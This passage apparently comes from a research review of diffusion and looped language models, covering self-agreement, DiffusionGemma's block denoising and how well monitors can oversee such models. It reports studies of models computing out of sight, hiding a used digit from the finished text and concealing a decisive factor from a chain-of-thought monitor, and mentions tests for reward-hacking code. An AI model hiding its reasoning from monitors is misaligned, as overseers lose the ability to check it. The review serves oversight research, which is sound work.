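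Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that when models give numerical ratings of states such as emotions, the ratings mostly reflect the network's state after it has read the question, not the earlier state that researchers want to measure. Training may improve accuracy. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models trained in the usual way to report simple internal signals learned to rely on other signals that tended to accompany them. Training on artificially altered values made their reports more accurate.

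These studies all use left-to-right models, including Mamba-3, which keeps a running summary of the past instead of separate activations for every position. A right-to-left transformer would also store activations from the text it had already processed, but they would cover the end of the text instead of the beginning. Training one on the same text and repeating the intended-word experiment would show whether direction affects this kind of report.

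## Models that do not write left to right: agreement with their own output and openness to oversight

When a left-to-right model re-reads its own text, it gives each token the same probability as when it wrote it, because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, and those haven't changed. A diffusion model may choose a word while the words around it are still hidden, then assign that word a low probability once the whole text is visible. In *Introspective Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Jian and colleagues (2026) measured how far diffusion models disagree with their own output in this way.

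### Agreement on re-reading

Suppose a diffusion model is filling in three hidden tokens after "She works as", and it gives "an accountant." and "a lawyer." about equal probability. If it fills in all three in one denoising step, it predicts each token independently and may write "an lawyer." For each token, the table gives the probability the model assigned when writing it (q) and the probability the model assigns it given the preceding tokens when scoring the finished text (p).

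| Token | q | p | min(1, p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| lawyer | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The introspective acceptance rate is the average of the last column, which is 0.62 here. A token that becomes more probable on re-reading counts as 1, so it can't make up for one that becomes less probable.

Left-to-right models score 1 by construction, because p and q are the same number. On a test of following instructions, Yu and colleagues measured 0.699 for SDAR, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that writes in blocks, and 0.568 for LLaDA 2.0-flash. (Their paper gives the second model's size as 8 billion weights in one place and 100 billion in another.)

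Despite its name, the score doesn't measure self-knowledge, because a left-to-right network with random weights would also score 1. So would the GPT-4 models that could not judge the sampling temperature of their own sentences.

It also favours one order of writing, because p is always a left-to-right prediction. A perfect right-to-left model of the four-text language from the first section writes ab by choosing b with probability 0.5 and then a with probability 0.8. From left to right, a has a probability of 0.6 and b after a has 2/3, so a counts as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and b as 1. The average score over all four texts is 0.84, even though the model has learned the language perfectly. The low scores of SDAR and LLaDA could therefore come partly from real contradictions, such as "an lawyer", and partly from writing in a different order, and Yu and colleagues don't separate the two.

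### Training a model to agree with itself

To restore agreement, Yu and colleagues trained left-to-right Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights to propose several tokens at once. They kept the causal mask and still used the output at each position to predict the next token, whereas a standard masked diffusion model uses it to predict the hidden token at that same position.

The network trains on two copies of each text, one with every token hidden and one complete. The loss is

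loss = L_hidden + s × L_complete, where s = L_hidden / L_complete

L_complete is the ordinary next-token loss and trains the probabilities p. L_hidden trains the proposals q. Hidden tokens are harder to predict, so L_hidden is usually larger and could dominate training. The ratio s balances the two losses. If L_hidden were 6 and L_complete were 2, s would be 3 and both parts would count equally. The program treats s as fixed within each training step, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the ratio.

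To write, the program places a few hidden tokens after the text. One pass through the network produces an ordinary next token and several guesses at the tokens after it. In the next pass, the network computes p for each guess and makes new guesses at later tokens. The program keeps each guess with probability min(1, p/q). When it rejects one, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q and discards the guesses that follow.

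This procedure gives the finished text the same distribution as writing one token at a time. Suppose "lawyer" and "accountant" are the only candidates after "an", and q assigns them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 while p assigns them 0.02 and 0.98. The model proposes "lawyer" 40% of the time and the program keeps it in 5% of those cases, so "lawyer" appears 2% of the time, which matches its probability under p.

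The converted models had acceptance rates close to 1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 69.6%, compared with 73.1% for the original Qwen3 and 10.0% for SDAR, which also started from Qwen3. The smaller model averaged 2.96 tokens per pass when it proposed up to four at a time.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the same amount of data but let tokens within a block attend to each other in both directions and had each position predict its own token. This model scored 60.3% on a programming test, compared with 92.7% for their method, and 80.0% on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 82.4%. They conclude that a model that disagrees with its own output accumulates errors over long stretches of reasoning, which would explain why the scores on the knowledge test were so close.

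Qwen3's weights had adapted to a causal mask over its whole training, and the conversion used only 4.5 billion tokens, so a model that has to learn a new attention pattern in that time may also do worse for reasons unrelated to consistency. The converted models mostly avoid the problem rather than solve it, because they guess ahead but check every guess from left to right and never use a later word to choose an earlier one. It is still unknown whether a model that writes in a flexible order can reach the same level of agreement.

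### How DiffusionGemma fills a block

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses later words to choose earlier ones. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, a left-to-right model with about 25 billion weights, using less than 10% of that model's training tokens. The two models therefore share most of their training, and DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right with only a small loss in quality. They are well matched for studying how a model writes, but comparing them can't show what a model would be like if it had never trained left to right.

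DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. The program first fills the block with random tokens, whereas LLaDA starts with masked tokens. In each denoising step, the network reads the prompt and the whole block and computes new probabilities for every position. The program then draws a token at each position, keeps those the network predicts with fairly high confidence, and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

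The program measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. It ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy and keeps the token at each position if the entropies ranked before it total no more than 0.1. If the entropies were 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.3 and 1.2, it would keep the first four tokens, because the first three entropies total 0.09. It would replace the fifth, because the first four total 0.39.

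A block takes about 12 steps on average and 48 at most. The program then adds the finished block to the prompt and starts another. Within a block there is no causal mask, and any step can change any token, so a word near the end can affect one near the beginning. The model can't change finished blocks, so it writes the blocks in order from left to right.

Along with the tokens, the program passes an average vector for each position from one step to the next. It computes this by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them. If the network gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the next step receives a mixture of the two vectors, but a person reading the block sees only one digit.

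### How long the model can compute unread

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked whether this makes the model harder to oversee. One of their measures is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state people can read. In a left-to-right model, a long chain has to pass through the tokens the model writes, whereas in DiffusionGemma it can run through all the denoising steps of a block before any finished text appears.

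An automated analysis gave these upper bounds:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of that, because the program normally stops after 12 to 16. Even so, the answer depends mostly on whether people can read the states between steps.

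To test this, they removed most of the information from the mixtures. In one version they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and in another only tokens with a probability above 0.03. They made all the other tokens equally probable, so that those tokens could carry no message. Neither change hurt the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests. The model can therefore work with a list of tokens at each position that is short enough for a person to read.

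A list of tokens is useful only if the tokens mean what they seem to mean. Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the listed tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token within ten positions in either direction, or was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those final tokens. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of tokens met this standard even in the first steps. Only about 1,100 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary could qualify at any position, so a token picked at random would rarely pass, though commas and other common tokens would pass more easily.

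Among the eight most probable tokens, many in the later steps had no such explanation. By then the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning there.

This is fairly good evidence for the lower figure of 1.1, but it has two gaps. The capability results are averages, so a few problems might still depend on the information the researchers removed. And a token can match the final text while also serving some other purpose in the computation. The same concern applies to the written reasoning of left-to-right models, but people at least have complete sentences to judge there.

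Looped models still write left to right, but they gain depth by running the same layers several times before producing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a monitor could find the decisive factor in such a model's written reasoning after a prompt had told the model to conceal it. When a model with 1.4 billion weights went from four loops to eight, the monitor's success rate fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering problems. Some other tasks showed weaker or different trends. However, looped models were not much harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, according to a news report cited in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026).

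Ordinary progress in next-token training may also make models harder to oversee. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with a lower loss after their initial training reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

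### Words that appear out of order

A person who can read each state may still be unable to follow how the model got from one to the next. In a left-to-right model, the cause of a word must lie in the text before it or in the computation at that point, while in a diffusion model it could lie anywhere in the block. Engels and colleagues looked at several examples step by step.

In one, they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to give the answer before its reasoning. At the third step, the model was divided between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit number. Because a second digit would push every later token along by one place, the block held two overlapping versions of the sentence. At the fourth step the model favoured 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, worked out the square roots of the two limits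 and changed the answer to 8. (The squares are those of 21 to 28; 9 would be right only if 400 itself counted.)

A left-to-right model that has to answer first can't revise its answer after writing the reasoning. DiffusionGemma can, but it sometimes kept an early answer anyway, especially when a correction would have moved the tokens that followed.

DiffusionGemma also writes code out of order. Asked for a Python function, it first wrote the function's name and the marks around the code, then the main loop, then the variables and comments that come before the loop. Anyone who saves the intermediate steps can see some later words appear in the block before earlier ones, whereas in a left-to-right model, researchers have to search the network's internal activity for signs that it has planned a later word.

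Sometimes the model predicts a word before it determines the word's position. While writing a description of a function that checks brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions before deciding on the final ones. Engels and colleagues worry that a model could follow several lines of thought at once in this way, making it hard for a reader to tell which tokens belong together. They found overlapping versions that differed in spacing, as with the square numbers, but no convincing case of two versions with quite different meanings.

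In the most important example for oversight, DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for instance, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need 13 to work out that 8 + 13 = 21. The model often wrote the 3 first, completed the later numbers and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". Someone who read only the finished text would not see the digit that the model had apparently used in its calculation.

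This interpretation is tentative because the evidence is the order in which the tokens appeared. Studies of rhymes and articles in left-to-right models changed an internal representation and observed the effect on the text. Engels and colleagues list a comparable intervention between denoising steps as future work, and they don't know how common any of these behaviours are.

### What a monitor can infer

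Engels and colleagues compared how easily an observer can oversee the two models in practice, using tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A monitor reads a model's reasoning and answer and tries to infer something about how the model reached that answer. In some tests, the researchers change the prompt in a way that affects the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the effect in the text. In others, every correct solution must use one of a few known steps, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find one.

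DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar scores. The comparison excludes five datasets because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the changed prompts. A third kind of test looks for misconduct, such as code that passes the tests of an impossible task. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public dataset of this kind, so the results don't show how well a monitor would catch its misconduct.

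DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma on every test. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so this should have lowered DiffusionGemma's score, and it might have done better than Gemma with equally long reasoning. The researchers couldn't check this because they couldn't set how long either model reasoned.

The other difference works in the opposite direction. The answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, so a monitor that reads the finished blocks sees much the same step-by-step reasoning as in a left-to-right model. Monitoring is harder when DiffusionGemma can solve a problem within one block, because all of its out-of-order reasoning could take place before any text is final. Engels and colleagues didn't test this case separately, and larger blocks would make it more common.

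DiffusionGemma learned to reason in ordinary sentences as a left-to-right model and may simply have kept doing so. Engels and colleagues warn that their results may depend on how its developers trained it, and that future diffusion models could have less readable states. They also suggest giving the monitor the most probable tokens from each denoising step. This would make its prompts much longer and more expensive, but it might make a diffusion model easier to monitor than a left-to-right one, because the prompts would include alternatives the model dropped.

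### Self-prediction without left-to-right writing

A search in early December 2026 found no study that tests whether a diffusion or masked language model can predict its own answers or report on its internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states, and the experiments it reviews used left-to-right models. Engels and colleagues list more than 20 open questions about DiffusionGemma, none of them about self-knowledge.

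The closest work uses the denoising steps to judge whether an answer is reliable. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, took the model's provisional answer at each step and measured how much its meaning differed from that of the final answer. With T steps, their score is

uncertainty = (1/T) × Σ D(provisional answer at step t, final answer)

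where D is the difference in meaning. A high score means that the model settled on its answer late, which they treat as a warning that the answer may be false. Combined with the model's own probabilities, the score came close to the best methods that compare many separate answers, at as little as a hundredth of the extra computation. But a separate program computes it from the outside, so it doesn't show whether the model could report its own uncertainty.

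A self-prediction test would be especially informative because the two kinds of model should differ in which words are hard to predict. For a left-to-right model, the third word of its answer should be harder to predict than the first, but for a diffusion model it may not be, because after its first step the model has a provisional prediction for every position.

DiffusionGemma's early predictions of length support the same conclusion. When Engels and colleagues asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted with near certainty after one step that nothing would follow position 55, although it had not yet chosen most of the words. The final answer was 50 tokens long. They estimate the expected length by adding up each position's probability of not being empty. For example, probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0 for four positions would give an expected length of 2.3 tokens.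 The estimate after one step stayed close to the true length when they asked for different numbers of sentences.

Most of Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict the length of their replies, but that result isn't directly comparable with this one. Those models had to answer a question about a hypothetical reply, whereas Engels and colleagues read the length from DiffusionGemma's probabilities while it was already writing. Nobody has shown that DiffusionGemma could use that information to answer a question.

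Asking DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 the same hypothetical questions would be a fairer comparison. The researchers would also have to save the denoising steps, because DiffusionGemma could write a draft of its answer in the block, count its words and replace the draft with the number.
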